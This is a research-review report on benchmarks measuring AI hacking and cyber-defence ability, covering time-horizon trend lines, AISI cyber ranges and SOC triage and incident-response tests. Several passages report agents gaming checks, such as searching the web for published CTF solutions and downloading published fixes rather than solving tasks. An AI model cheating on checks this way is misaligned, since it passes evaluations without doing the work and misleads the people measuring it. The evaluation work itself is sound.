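Attack benchmarks had a head start because people had been writing hacking puzzles for competitions for years. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) describes how InterCode-CTF took 100 challenges from picoCTF, an educational site for school pupils, and the NYU benchmark took 200 from the CSAW competitions of 2017–2023. Cybench drew on four professional contests. The puzzles came with answers, a rough level of difficulty and often published solutions, but they still needed some work. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) found and repaired faults in 6% of the challenges in existing benchmarks.

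Defenders have competitions too, such as Splunk's Boss of the SOC, but AI testers have drawn on them far less.

Governments and AI companies started with attack because they wanted to know whether a model was dangerous. Many companies' safety frameworks tie safeguards to levels of hacking ability. Montenegro reports that the UK and US government institutes compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best closed ones. In July 2026 the open models were about four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months a year earlier. Officials can use this gap to estimate how long they have before a capability spreads, which they couldn't do with a triage benchmark.

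Testing whether a model is dangerous is also simpler than testing whether it is reliable. One success in ten attempts is enough to show that a model can break into a system, and an attacker can try again. A security operations centre that wants to hand its night shift to a model needs to know how often the model fails, and on which tasks.

### Checkable tasks are also training tasks

AI companies improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. A program that scores a benchmark can also supply the reward. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) recommends training in cyber ranges for this reason, since an exploit either triggers the flaw or fails. If companies train models on tasks they can check, and then test them on the same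 kinds of task, the gap between tests of attack and tests of defence could keep growing.

In one task described in Xiaomi's report on *MiMo-V2.6*, the agent had to reproduce a described flaw by finding an input that makes the program crash. The check "doubles as the RL reward", so Xiaomi wanted it to be accurate, cheap to run and consistent. It rejected AI judges because their verdicts changed from run to run. It also rejected CyberGym's method, which checks that the input crashes the unpatched version of a program but not the patched one, because an incomplete patch makes correct answers look wrong. Xiaomi's own program compares the type and location of the crash with those in the original bug report.

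Xiaomi's score on CyberGym rose from 40.0 with its previous model to 94.0 with this one. General improvement in the model could explain much of that gain, since scores also rose from 19.0 to 71.9 on the coding test DeepSWE and from 25.0 to 62.0 on a test of workplace tasks. The effect of security training is unclear, because security made up only 4% of the reinforcement-learning tasks and Xiaomi reports no comparison run without them. All five of Xiaomi's security tests involve reproducing or exploiting flaws, so the report does not show whether the model also got better at triage.

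CTF-Dojo, a collection of training puzzles, provides more direct evidence. Its developers trained three sizes of an open model, Qwen3, on 486 successful attempts at hacking challenges. Milner and colleagues put the improvement at up to 11.6 percentage points. They also object that the only check on those attempts was whether they captured the flag, so a model may have learned shortcuts along with skills.

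So training on checkable attack tasks can make models better at attack tests. The larger claim, that defence lags because its tasks are hard to check, rests mostly on argument. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) say they think there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected AI research papers written by leading agents. This suggests that models are still weak at one open-ended task, but it doesn't measure a growing gap, and it isn't about security. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reports a similar view from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who includes finding security flaws among the areas of rapid progress. Part of any such gap may come from measurement, since progress is easier to see on tasks that a program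 can mark.

Some defensive work can already be checked. *Minerva* (2026) describes training on threat intelligence, the study of attackers and their methods, with automatically checked rewards. Software repair is a bigger example. Tests can confirm that a bug is gone and that everything else still works. Coding tasks, including repairs, made up 68% of Xiaomi's reinforcement-learning tasks. Agents can cheat on checkable tasks, though, and Xiaomi caught some downloading the published fix instead of working it out.

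Models can also be trained on work that a program can't mark. For office tasks, Xiaomi used a second AI model to grade the open-ended parts against a list of requirements, and a similar method could probably work for incident reports. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studies training with checks that can prove an answer wrong but can't prove it right. Test attacks are a similar kind of check on a network's defences, because a successful attack proves there is a weakness, but surviving every attack doesn't prove the network is secure.

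Researchers could settle more of this by training two copies of a model, one with attack tasks and one without, and testing both on attack and triage. If attack training also improved triage, the imbalance in training would matter less than Montenegro expects.

### The case for measuring attack first

Zhuo and colleagues defend the emphasis on attack. They argue that criminals will use AI agents whatever AI companies do, because attackers can strip the safeguards from open-weight models and cheap attacks are profitable even if most fail. Defenders therefore need to know what such agents can do. Zhuo and colleagues think the best way to find out is to build the agents in closed cyber ranges, and that only defensive agents trained on the results should be released. Their February 2026 review of benchmarks found gaps in the coverage of both attack, such as chaining several exploits together,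 and defence, such as finding the root cause of a flaw.

This is a good argument for testing attack, and perhaps for having started there, but a weaker one for leaving defence until later. Zhuo and colleagues expect their hacking agents to produce mainly suggested patches and tests that stop old flaws from returning, which help programmers more than the SOC. Many intrusions also don't begin with a software flaw. CrowdStrike cites Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, in which exploited flaws were the most common way in, at 31% of cases. The rest began in other ways, such as stolen passwords and phishing. An official who knows that a model is good at exploits also still doesn't know whether defenders with the same model could keep up.

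Some of the loudest complaints about the gap come from companies that would profit from a change. CrowdStrike accuses public benchmarks of "agenda capture", meaning that they reflect the interests of the people who build them. It proposes customer-specific tests that use real telemetry, which it is unusually well placed to provide, and then invites readers to try its software. Montenegro advises security vendors to build the missing oracle, and Futurum sells research and consulting to technology companies. Academic researchers with no product to sell make many of the same criticisms, so there is little doubt that the gap exists. CrowdStrike's remedy deserves more suspicion, because outsiders couldn't check a score from a private test on private logs.

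## How are the published trend lines for AI hacking drawn?

Hacking competitions leave a record of how long people took to capture flags. Researchers have used such times to draw the trend lines behind headlines about AI hacking ability doubling every few months. Sean Peters, a software engineer, drew an early one in a July 2025 research note, *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*. Lyptus Research, a small group in Sydney that Peters founded, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) have since published their own. All three use a method that METR, a research non-profit, applied to software engineering.

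### From solving times to a time horizon

The method measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. Researchers record that time for every task, run a model on all of them, and fit a curve to its successes and failures. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve falls to a chosen success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Researchers then plot the horizons of many models against the models' release dates and fit a trend line.

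The curve comes from item response theory, which exam designers use to compare students who sat different papers. If a student has ability *θ* and a question has difficulty *β*, the probability of a right answer is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *β*)))

where *a* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as questions get harder. A student whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. To apply this to AI models, let *t* be the time a human expert needs for a task, and let *h* be the task length at which the model has an even chance. Putting ln *t* in place of the difficulty and ln *h* in place of the ability gives

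*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*a*)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, and the fitting program picks the *h* and *a* that make the recorded results most likely. Because of the logarithm, going from 5 minutes to 10 counts as the same increase in difficulty as going from 5 hours to 10.

Suppose a model has an *h* of 60 minutes and an *a* of 1. Its odds of success are then 60 divided by the length of the task in minutes. On a 15-minute task, the odds are four to one, which is an 80% chance. On a four-hour task, they are one to four, or 20%. The same model therefore has a 50% horizon of an hour and an 80% horizon of a quarter of an hour. For any success rate *p*, the horizon is

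*h*ₚ = *h* × ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^(1/*a*)

With a flatter curve (an *a* of 0.5), the 80% horizon would be under four minutes. The headline figures from Lyptus are for a 50% success rate and AISI's are for 80%, so the two can't be compared directly.

The trend line is an exponential. If *T* is a model's release date and *h*₀ is the horizon at some starting date *T*₀, then

*h*(*T*) = *h*₀ × 2^((*T* − *T*₀)/*D*)

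where *D* is the doubling time. On a logarithmic scale, this is a straight line with a slope of 1/*D*. Peters and AISI fit it only to models that were among the most capable of their time.

Mistakes in the human times can distort the horizons more than the doubling time. If every task really takes people twice as long as the researchers thought, all the horizons double, but the doubling time doesn't change. A mistake that is proportionally larger for longer tasks does change it. If the researchers recorded a task of *t* minutes as *t*^1.1 minutes, a true hour would become an hour and a half, a true ten hours would become nineteen, and a real doubling time of 5.7 months would come out as 5.2.

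### From a hobby project to ten professionals

Peters combined five sets of tasks, 552 in all. They ranged from terminal commands that take a second to Cybench's hardest challenge, which takes about 25 hours. Each model tried each task once. The best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of six minutes, and the horizon had doubled about every five months since GPT-2 in 2019.

Peters acknowledges several weaknesses in the note. Only Cybench came with recorded human times, so Peters, who isn't a security professional, estimated most of the others with help from an AI model. All the longer tasks were capture-the-flag challenges. Peters assumed that GPT-2 and GPT-3, which could only continue a piece of text, would score zero on all of these, so the early end of the line depends entirely on simple terminal commands. Peters also caught models searching the web for published solutions, and then tightened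 their internet access.

Lyptus Research tried to fix much of this in *Offensive Cyber Time Horizons*, published in April 2026. Clark (2026) quotes its main results in *Import AI 452*. The study added two benchmarks of real software flaws, CVE-Bench and CyberGym, to the original five. It used 291 tasks, and ten offensive security professionals helped calibrate the human times. GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 3.2 hours. Horizons had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, or every 5.7 months counting only models released since 2024. These two models, the newest in the study, were above both trend lines.

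The figures 9.8 and 5.7 differ because the two trend lines start at different dates. Only three of the models Clark lists came out before 2024 (GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5), and they strongly influence the longer line because they sit alone at one end of it. The shorter line probably describes recent progress better, but it covers only about two years.

The two studies also show how much the level depends on measurement. At a doubling time of five months, Peters's six-minute horizon in mid-2025 should have grown to about 18 minutes by early 2026. Lyptus measured about three hours, roughly ten times as much. Models may have improved faster than the earlier line implied, but better timings and larger budgets probably explain a good part of the difference. Peters allowed at most 25 tool calls per challenge, and the Cybench times came from elite teams, whose speed makes a model's horizon look shorter.

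A model's measured horizon depends heavily on its token budget. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus raised its limit from two million to ten million tokens per task. That is 1.76 doublings, or about ten months of progress on the trend line that doubles every 5.7 months, without any change to the model.

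There are two reasons to treat the 10.5 hours with caution. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a short summary of the study, Lyptus gave the larger budget only to tasks that the model had failed. This also gave the model another chance at tasks it had failed through bad luck, without retesting those it had passed through good luck. The same summary puts the top of the longest benchmark's range at 6.8 hours. If that is right, the 10.5 hours is longer than any task the model attempted, so it depends on the shape of the fitted curve.

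In Lyptus Research's funding appeal, *An early-stage AI safety research group based in Sydney, Australia*, Peters writes that the dataset "would certainly be saturated at higher token budgets". Joel Becker of METR, who recommended the grants, comments there that the study compares favourably with AISI's similar work, but he guesses that the most recent models would saturate all its tasks and asks for dramatically harder ones. Those would require more money, and Lyptus had spent its whole $73,000 on the work so far.

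### The AI Security Institute's series

AISI has its own suite of self-contained tasks, in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses in a target system. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (spring 2026) gives time horizons at 80% success, such as 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months for models released since reasoning models appeared in late 2024. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, performed well above both trend lines. AISI says it is unclear whether these results are an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. It also calls the exponential trend an imperfect model of past results, not a prediction or a law.

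AISI recalculated its pre-Mythos doubling time leaving out one model at a time, and the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The slope therefore doesn't depend heavily on any single model, but this check doesn't test the choice of tasks, which all the models share. AISI calculates that METR's software engineering results imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024. (METR's 2025 paper, which Peters followed, had put it at about seven months.) The similarity suggests that general improvements in AI models drive much of the progress in hacking.

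AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, which keeps results comparable over time but understates what the models can do. AISI found that without the limit, success rates are so high that it can't calculate time horizons. A model that solves every task has no finite time horizon, because a longer horizon always fits the results better.

Even with the limit, the newest models are close to that point. The longest task in the suite takes 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and the sixth once AISI removed the limit. AISI estimates its uncertainty by randomly resampling the tasks and runs a thousand times and refitting the curve each time. For these two models, the upper end of the resulting range is very high because the suite has no harder tasks to show where they would start to fail.

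Six tasks are also too few to estimate a success rate precisely. A model that could solve only 61% of all such tasks would solve all six in a random sample one time in twenty, and one that could solve 80% would do so about one time in four. Any 80% horizon near eight hours therefore depends heavily on results from shorter tasks.

The human completion times are also least reliable for the longest tasks. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and used estimates for the rest, with only a few timings for the six longest. Errors concentrated in long tasks can distort the estimated doubling time, and they would most affect the results for the strongest models, whose time horizons fall in that range.

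AISI still uses the suite to compare models. In July 2026, it ran 70 of the tasks with the same token limit and found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which had come out four months earlier. Lyptus had estimated that an older version, GLM-5, was 5.7 months behind the best closed models. The two lags are reasonably close for estimates from different tasks.

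### Whole networks instead of single tasks

A cyber range requires a complete attack, so it is harder to saturate than a set of puzzles. AISI had only two ranges when it published its series, so it doesn't use them to estimate time horizons. The ranges do give a rough check on whether skill at short tasks carries over to long ones.

| Range | What the attacker faces | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
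| The Last Ones | 32 steps through a small company network; the attacker starts inside, with no active defence | Mythos Preview 6 of 10, GPT-5.5 3 of 10, Kimi K3 1 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | A small undefended network; the attacker starts inside | Mythos Preview 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | A network with stronger security controls and no planted route; nobody watching or responding | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12, GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11 completed runs, GPT-5.6 Sol none |

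According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of export controls on AI, a human expert would take about twenty hours to complete the range The Last Ones. The study also describes a joint test by AISI and its US counterpart in July 2026, in which Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. The best closed models finished the range six or seven times in ten.

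Finishing a twenty-hour attack more than half the time suggests a far longer horizon than the three hours Lyptus found a few months earlier, but the two results aren't directly comparable. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens on its ranges, fifty times Lyptus's standard limit. The Last Ones is a single network, and a model might be unusually good or bad at its 32 steps. AISI also found that a later version of Mythos Preview did better than the one it first tested and was the first to finish both ranges. Trend lines that give each model one release date and one score miss such changes.

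AISI's Zero Energy range provides the latest evidence. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, published 1 December 2026) reports that both models solved the range in every completed run, using routes the testers hadn't put there. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the public may not get the same results. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per solution was $168 and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes. It adds that AISI took five months to build the range, and that models solved it the first time it was used.

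The range is still easier to attack than a real company's network. It has no cloud systems, real users or security team. A configuration mistake also gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended, though no login details. AISI says the results don't show whether a model could avoid detection in a live network.

A result like this also can't extend a trend line. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it every time, so the range shows a large improvement among models released between July and November 2026. To estimate a slope, AISI would need several ranges of increasing difficulty and the time humans take to complete each one.

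### Epoch AI's index

In the June 2026 review for Epoch AI, Ho combines all the benchmark scores into one index instead of using human completion times. Scores on the index have risen in a roughly straight line since early 2025, so a model's lead over the trend can be expressed in months. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

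Those intervals overlap considerably, but the review gives good reasons to think the difference is real. Mythos Preview had saturated Cybench and CyberGym, so it could hardly score higher than GPT-5.5 on them. It made its largest gains on newer and harder tests, including ExploitGym and AISI's ranges. Some early comparisons also used a weaker version of Mythos Preview, which performed close to GPT-5.5.

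Epoch AI uses its judgement to decide what counts as a perfect score. It treats 95% as the maximum on CyberGym because about 5% of the flaws have descriptions too vague to work from. On ExploitGym, it uses 65% because many of the flaws probably don't allow the full takeover that the test requires. It reports that any maximum of 50% or more gives much the same result.

Ho is more doubtful about gains in finding flaws. Across 21 organisations, many with early access to Mythos Preview, reports of serious flaws in May 2026 were 262% above the 2025 level. However, Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for this work, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with as much spending. In curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Ho knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code, so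 there is no trend line for this skill.

Epoch AI's index and the time-horizon studies both show fast progress, but they aren't independent. The index includes AISI's capture-the-flag suites and cyber ranges, along with Lyptus's results on two older benchmarks. It also shares Cybench, CVE-Bench and CyberGym with the Lyptus study. If those tasks misrepresent hacking, the same error would affect several of the trend lines.

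*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) provides useful evidence from other tasks. Their research organisation, RAND, had earlier asked people to attempt hacking challenges with the help of AI models from 2025. The help made no statistically significant difference, and participants almost never solved the harder challenges. When Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code running Sonnet and Opus 4.6, it solved each of them in under an hour. This improvement is in the same direction as the trend lines, but it may not be due to better models alone, because an agent also replaced a person asking for advice.

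### What a year of extrapolation gives

The projected horizon depends on the doubling time. Claude Opus 4.6 starts at 3.2 hours, and with a doubling time of 5.7 months, the formula gives 3.2 × 2^(12/5.7), or 13.8 hours, after one year. With a doubling time of 9.8 months, it gives 7.5 hours.

| Doubling time | Source | Growth in a year | 3.2 hours after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
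| 9.8 months | Lyptus, models since 2019 | 2.3 times | 7.5 hours | 17 hours |
| 8 months | AISI, November 2025 | 2.8 times | 9.1 hours | 26 hours |
| 5.7 months | Lyptus, models since 2024 | 4.3 times | 13.8 hours | 59 hours |
| 4.7 months | AISI, February 2026 | 5.9 times | 18.8 hours | 110 hours |

The AISI rows are only illustrative, because the 4.7-month figure is for 80% horizons and applying it to a 50% horizon assumes that the success curve is equally steep for every model. The range in the last column, from 17 to 110 hours, comes entirely from the choice of line. The starting point adds more uncertainty. The 5.7-month line gives 45 hours after one year if it starts from the 10.5 hours that GPT-5.3 Codex reached with a larger budget.

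The existing tasks could not test most of these forecasts. AISI's longest task takes 12 hours, so its suite could not confirm a horizon of 13.8 hours, let alone one of 59 hours. The results from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 suggest that the slower trend lines are already out of date, but it is hard to say by how much because both models pass nearly every task.

A forecast can also depend on how its units are defined. Peters wrote that at a five-month doubling time, a six-minute horizon would reach a full week in a little over five years. A week of 168 hours is 10.7 doublings away, which would take about four and a half years. If a week means 40 hours of an expert's working time, it would take about three years and seven months.

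Britain's National Cyber Security Centre makes a simpler forecast that doesn't use a doubling time. According to KBY Technologies, the centre starts from AISI's finding that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to six months, and concludes that abilities like those seen on Zero Energy will probably reach open models during 2027. The forecast depends only on the lag staying about the same.

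In a late 2025 follow-up note, Peters argued that such trend lines are useful mainly because people understand them. A policymaker can grasp that a model completes a six-minute hacking task half the time, and can then ask what would have to happen before it could complete a day-long one. Peters doesn't claim that the lines are enough to determine how dangerous a model is.

### Lines for defence

Peters, Lyptus and AISI all test attack skills, though the first two include some general terminal commands. Epoch AI's index also consists almost entirely of attack tests, so it could hardly show a change in defensive ability in either direction. Its one benchmark explicitly about defence is Microsoft's CTI-REALM, in which a model reads reports about attackers and writes detection rules for telemetry.

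In a 2025 note, Peters suggested comparing time horizons for defence and offence as one idea for further work. The projects that Lyptus listed in 2026 instead concern attack and the control of AI agents, including a plan to pit models against human professionals in attacks on consenting businesses. AISI plans to add active defences to its ranges, but that would measure how well an AI attacker copes with them, not how well an AI can defend.

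The formula would also work for defence. Researchers would need investigation or repair tasks with a clear pass or fail, ranging from minutes to days in length, and the time a competent analyst or programmer takes on each.

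## How well do AI agents investigate alerts and respond to intrusions?

AI agents now answer most questions about a recorded intrusion correctly, at least when given the right evidence. They do worse when they have to find the evidence themselves, and the remedies they propose are often incomplete. Benchmarks have so far provided very little evidence about whether an agent could stop an active intruder.

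### Dismissing or escalating an alert

ALERT-BENCH (Tsegai et al., October 2026), in which an agent dismisses or escalates one alert at a time, comes closest to a triage analyst's job. The agent has five tools for searching the telemetry and can, for example, look for other alerts on the same machine or trace what an account did. Most of the 1,247 alerts come from ordinary activity, including 433 from successful email logins.

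Tsegai and colleagues first ran five common agent designs, all with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (April 2025). The simplest, which makes up to three searches and then decides, did best but still dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts. A design that runs three separate investigations and takes a majority vote missed 54.2%. Another, which writes checking questions and then revises its answer, missed 70.2%. These two each used more than five times as many tokens as the simplest design.

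Judging from the transcripts, the agents often took an empty search result as a sign that nothing was wrong, though it may just mean that the agent searched for the wrong thing. One design, which searches step by step, dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, but only 30.3% when at least one did. An agent that reviewed its own decisions corrected 16 mistakes but turned 79 correct decisions into wrong ones. The five designs also missed different attacks. A SOC that acted on an escalation from any of them would have received 199 of the 225 attack alerts, along with 143 harmless ones.

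Tsegai and colleagues then designed their own system, AIDA, which missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts with the same model. One copy of the model gathers evidence and commits to a verdict. A second copy looks for weaknesses in the verdict without seeing the first copy's reasoning, and a third makes the final decision or asks for more searches. AIDA may dismiss an alert only if it has found evidence of innocent activity or has searched thoroughly enough.

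The debate between AIDA's copies may matter less than their search for evidence. Tsegai and colleagues removed parts of AIDA and compared the results on 300 of the alerts, using the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of attacks caught and has a maximum of 1. The full system scored 0.952. The first copy alone scored 0.917 with less than a fifth of the tokens, and the difference in score could be due to chance. The best of the five common designs scored 0.744 on the full set of alerts, so most of AIDA's gain seems to come from how it gathers evidence.

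AIDA's 96.9% catch rate is weak evidence of how well it detects the later stages of an intrusion. In 220 of the 225 attack alerts, the attacker was only probing a web server for hidden pages or for known flaws in WordPress, a program for running websites. Of the other five alerts, AIDA missed all three from a scan for running services and one of the two from the attacker gaining administrator rights. On a second recorded attack, which included password cracking and data theft, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts with two false alarms, but 20 alerts is a small sample.

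Performance depends heavily on the underlying model. With the same design and 300 alerts, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had an F1 score of 0.098, while the similarly small Qwen3.5 9B matched GPT-4.1 at 0.952. Using a small model that performs this well could reduce costs. AIDA costs about 11 cents per alert with GPT-4.1, so a SOC with as many network alerts as the Illinois supercomputing centre, 24,000 to 134,000 a day, would pay roughly $2,600 to $14,600 a day.

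Agents do much better on the triage test in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, which is part of the SIABench benchmark. GPT-5 scored 98% on the balanced set of 100 alerts. In a second set, it dismissed all 30 false alerts and caught four of the five real ones. But SIABench gives the agent a recording of the network traffic around the alert, cut to about 10,000 packets, so the agent doesn't have to work out where to look. GPT-5 is also a stronger model than GPT-4.1. Running GPT-5 on ALERT-BENCH would show how much of the difference comes from the model.

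### Questions about a finished attack

The larger part of SIABench tests investigation. This part has 25 incidents with 229 questions, taken from websites that train defenders. The evidence includes copies of a computer's memory, recorded network traffic, malicious files and phishing emails. The agent works at a command line, can install forensic tools, and answers each incident's questions one after another.

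The developers rewrote questions that gave too much away. For example, they replaced a question about which address had scanned the network with one about whether there was evidence of scanning and, if so, from where. They also changed file names and descriptions, because solutions to the exercises are public and a model might have memorized them.

| Model | Average share of an incident's questions answered correctly | Incidents fully solved, out of 25 |
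|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.7% | 8 |
| GPT-5 | 80.7% | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 71.0% | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 57.9% | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23.3% | 0 |

An incident has about nine questions on average, so even a model that answers four out of five correctly will rarely get all of them right. If Claude Sonnet 4.5's mistakes fell at random, it would have fully solved about four incidents. It solved eight because mistakes cluster within incidents. For example, an agent that fails to extract a malicious file from the network traffic can't answer later questions about that file. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every question about scanning correctly but only 71% of those about how the intruder first got in, which a response team needs to know to close off that route. GPT-5 answered 67% of the questions about initial entry correctly.

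The way models fail has also changed. GPT-4o gave up on 25.8% of the questions, whereas GPT-5 gave up on 0.4% and answered 14.9% incorrectly. GPT-5 did much better overall, but a confident wrong answer may waste more of an analyst's time than no answer.

To check for contamination, the developers also ran some models on exercises released after the models' training data ended. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's share of correct answers fell from 69% to 60%, and GPT-4o's from 55% to 37%. The developers see little sign of contamination because Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed ahead of GPT-4o. The size of the drops is less reassuring, because although the newer exercises may have been harder, memorised answers could also explain it. GPT-5 got 17 of 20 right on a separate, mostly easy set.

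ExCyTIn-Bench, by Wu and colleagues, tests how well agents investigate cloud logs. For each question, the agent has 25 steps to search the logs with database queries, and it gets no description of what each table contains. Wrong answers can earn partial credit, so an average score of 0.6 doesn't mean the agent solved 60% of the questions.

Among the 19 models that Wu and colleagues list by release date, GPT-4o scored 0.293, OpenAI's later o3 scored 0.456, GPT-5.1 scored 0.582, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.606. The best score has roughly doubled in about a year and a half, which is some of the clearest evidence of progress on any defensive task. This evidence comes from only eight staged attacks, though, and Claude Opus 4.5's scores on them ranged from 0.491 to 0.825.

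Much of the difficulty is finding the relevant records. On ExCyTIn-Bench, GPT-4o scored 0.260 with both the alerts table and the raw logs, 0.213 with only the raw logs, and 0.459 with only the alerts. Wu and colleagues wrote the questions from the alerts, so the benchmark mainly tests whether an agent can trace attacks that automatic detection has already flagged. It is less informative about attacks that set off no alert.

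In another experiment, GPT-4o scored 0.354 with a prompt that included worked examples, and 0.563 when it could try each question up to three times and only the best attempt counted. The second score overstates how well the agent would do in a security operations center, because picking the best attempt requires knowing the right answer, which analysts there don't have.

*CyberSOCEval*, part of a set of security tests from Meta, is a multiple-choice quiz on malware and threat intelligence. In the malware half, the model reads a report from a sandbox, an isolated machine that runs a suspicious file and records what it does. In the other half, it reads published reports about attackers. A question may have several right answers. Under strict scoring, the model gets credit only if it picks all the right options and no others. The lenient score is the number of right options the model picked,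 divided by the number of options that are right, picked or both. If the right options are A and C and the model picks A, B and C, its strict score is zero and its lenient score is two-thirds.

According to *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)*, a review of security benchmarks by SentinelLABS, the research team of the security vendor SentinelOne, models scored from the teens to the high twenties in per cent on the malware questions, by the strict measure, and about 43–53% on the reports about attackers. Guessing would earn 0.63% and 1.7% respectively, so the models clearly understood much of the evidence. The malware questions are also expensive to run, with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) left out this half of the benchmark because its models could read only about 8,000 tokens.

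### Alert parroting

Like the analysts whom Moosmann and colleagues tested, an agent can reach the right verdict without finding out what happened. Suppose an alert flags the use of a company's access key from an unfamiliar address. One agent writes that the key was used from an unfamiliar address, says this suggests theft, and recommends escalating the alert. Another finds that someone then used the key to get into a second account, open several storage folders and copy their contents to an outside address. Both agents reach the right verdict, but the first has only repeated the alert. *SIR-Bench*, built by engineers at Amazon Web Services, calls this "alert parroting" and tries to measure it.

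The engineers took 129 incident patterns from Amazon's own security records, removed details that could identify customers, and replayed them in working cloud environments. An AI model wrote variations with different names, regions and timings, and security engineers rejected about 15% of these as unrealistic. This produced 794 cases, 475 of them attacks and 319 harmless. For each case, the engineers listed the facts a good investigation should find and marked the novel ones. A finding is novel if it is absent from the alert, is evidence for or against an attack, and requires the agent to look something up.

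A program then compares wording to count how many of the novel findings appear in the agent's report. Its results matched human reviewers' judgments 91.3% of the time. The engineers also check whether the evidence supports the verdict, starting from the assumption that nothing happened, so a report that only repeats the alert earns no credit. However, the count of findings doesn't deduct anything for false ones, so a long report with many claims has more chances to match.

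Amazon has tested only its own agent. It recognised 97.1% of the attacks, more than experienced analysts usually do, and correctly dismissed 73.4% of the harmless cases, within the analysts' range of 70–80%. On the benchmark's combined score, which gives far more weight to catching attacks, the agent got 0.942 and the analysts about 0.86. With equal weights, the scores would be about 0.84 and 0.81. The agent's lower accuracy on harmless cases matters a great deal in a working security operations centre, where nearly all alerts are harmless.

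The agent identified nearly every attack, but in those cases it uncovered only 41.9% of the novel findings that the engineers thought an investigation should produce. This is good evidence that judging an agent by its verdicts alone overstates how well it investigates.

Some of the published numbers are inconsistent, however. The results for the four types of case imply 100 false alarms, while the overall result gives 85. With 100, the agent would have correctly dismissed 69% of the harmless cases, just below the range for human analysts. The share of novel findings runs from 18.0% to 41.9% across the four types, which would average about 34%, so the overall figure of 41.9% looks too high. These discrepancies don't change the general picture, but they are a reason to wait for an independent run of the benchmark, which Amazon says it plans to release.

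### Cleaning up a compromised machine

*SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on the next stage, in which a team knows that a machine is compromised and must work out what to repair. The researchers, mostly at the Chinese company Alibaba, broke into ten cloud servers over real network connections and copied the disks. The agent gets a read-only copy of a disk and the alerts, vulnerability scans and configuration checks from a security product. It writes reports on the intrusion and on the machine's weaknesses, and a plan for fixing both.

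Only 30–40% of the attackers' actions were of a kind that triggers an alert. The rest left traces only in files and settings, so an agent that investigates only the alerts will miss most of the attack. In a typical case, an intruder installs a cryptocurrency miner and hides several ways to restart it after a reboot or clean-up, which security people call "persistence".

The benchmark has 280 checkpoints, each about one problem on one machine. The agent can earn three points for detection (finding the problem, backing it with evidence and naming its cause) and two for planning (proposing a correct fix and making it complete). Three AI models grade each report, and Wang and colleagues average their scores. The graders were also among the 23 models tested, but favouritism isn't obvious, since one of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, finished near the bottom.

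| Model | Detection | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.5% | 56.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 58.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.0% | 65.7% |
| GLM-5 | 64.9% | 45.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 76.3% | 59.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 62.1% | 50.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 65.8% | 43.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.7% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.7% | 36.0% |

Every model did better at detection than at planning, and none fully detected and fixed the problems on any of the ten machines. The plans were usually correct but incomplete. An agent would advise stopping the malicious program and deleting its file, but not changing the stolen passwords, blocking the intruder's connection or checking that the company's own service still worked. If a real team followed such a plan, the intruder could come back.

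The agents still found far more of what the intruder had hidden than a conventional scanner did. They detected between 38% and 79% of the persistence mechanisms, compared with 2.1% for the scanner. The gap was smaller for malicious programs, files and network addresses, of which the scanner detected 43.6%.

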